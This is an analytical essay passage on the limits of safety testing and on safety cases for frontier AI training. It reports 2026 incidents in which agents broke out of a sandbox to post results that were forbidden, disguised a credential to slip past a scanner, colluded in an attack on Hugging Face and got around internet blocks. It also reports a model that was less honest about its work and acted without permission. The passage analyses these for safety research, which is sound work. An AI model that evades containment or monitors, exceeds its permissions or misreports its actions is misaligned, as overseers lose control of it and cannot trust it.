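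A time horizon does not measure safety, whatever success rate it is calculated for, because an agent can fail a task harmlessly by giving up or complete it by doing something its user has forbidden.

### Incidents in 2026 that tests had not represented

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes forbidden actions of this kind by a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, staff asked it to improve the training of a small language model and to post the results only on the company's Slack, a messaging service. The instructions for the public benchmark were to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The agent spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub.

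Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, so its record with those models was weak evidence of how well it would contain a more persistent model. If a sandbox stops 99% of attempts, an agent that tries once has a 1% chance of escaping, while an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance.

In another case, a security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the agent. The agent disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and stated in its reasoning that it was doing so to get past the scanner. A scanner's miss rate on ordinary data is a poor guide to its reliability here, because the agent was searching for something the scanner would miss. Nobody outside the company had attacked the system. OpenAI observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome.

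OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reviews the agent's whole sequence of actions. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no numbers and designed the safeguards with those same failures in mind. It also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but an assessor can't calculate a limit on the failure rate from that without knowing the number of sessions.

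A week before that account appeared, in July 2026, OpenAI agents caused a more serious incident when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It judged that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers. Testing one isolated agent could not have revealed how hundreds would behave once they could communicate.

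OpenAI then strengthened its containment, but in September another agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models as a result.

The accounts show that these failures can happen and that existing tests and barriers did not prevent them. They don't give the number of comparable runs without an incident, so the failure rate can't be calculated from them. They also concern training, evaluation and internal use, so they can't be used to estimate how often a customer's agent would fail in the same way.

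### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to adopt safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) both tie a safety case to a given context of use. That context is hard to specify for a general-purpose model because users can ask it to do almost anything. The context of a training run is easier to describe because the developer controls the computers, the tasks and the network.

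OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and the growing cyber capabilities of the company's next model as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

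The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, which cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's practice in November. The main safeguards depend on different kinds of evidence:

| Safeguard | Main evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training, which rewards intended behaviour | Rate of misbehaviour in test tasks | Average behaviour on tasks like those |
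| Sandboxes | Attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to escape | No escape found by those attempts |
| No live internet access during training | Design and inspection of the network | A limit on what any agent can reach, if the network works as designed |
| Monitoring | Share of known misbehaviour detected | Average detection of similar misbehaviour |

The claims about alignment and monitoring rest mainly on average-case evidence. Alignment claims have a further problem, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in use. The guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests, and stopping if they do so too often. They also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automatic graders during training. Otherwise, training could teach the model to leave signs of misbehaviour out of its reasoning, where a monitor might have found them.

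Cutting off the model's internet access supports the strongest reliability claim, because it does not depend on predicting what the model will do. It still depends on the network actually blocking access, as the September incident showed.

OpenAI relies on several layers of safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. As with redundant detectors, their failures may be correlated, because an agent skilled enough to defeat the sandbox may also be good at avoiding the monitor. Red teams should therefore have to defeat both in the same test.

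The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the finished model. Other documents cover deployed models, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies to models released externally and, for some risks, to models used inside the company. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from internal use to release. It says it relies more on containment during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls as a model gains wider access. This shift is hard to avoid, because many customers want agents that can use the internet. But it makes the safety argument depend more on average-case evidence just as the model meets a wider range of conditions.

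Average-case tests can still justify stopping a release, because failures that show up in ordinary tests are common enough to matter. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission.

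OpenAI went further on 30 November and proposed that all leading developers have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested defining common benchmarks partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is calculated from the average loss per token, so it may be a reasonable way to decide when a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards, but it can't show that the safeguards are sufficient. Two models with the same average loss can differ greatly in their rarest and most harmful actions.
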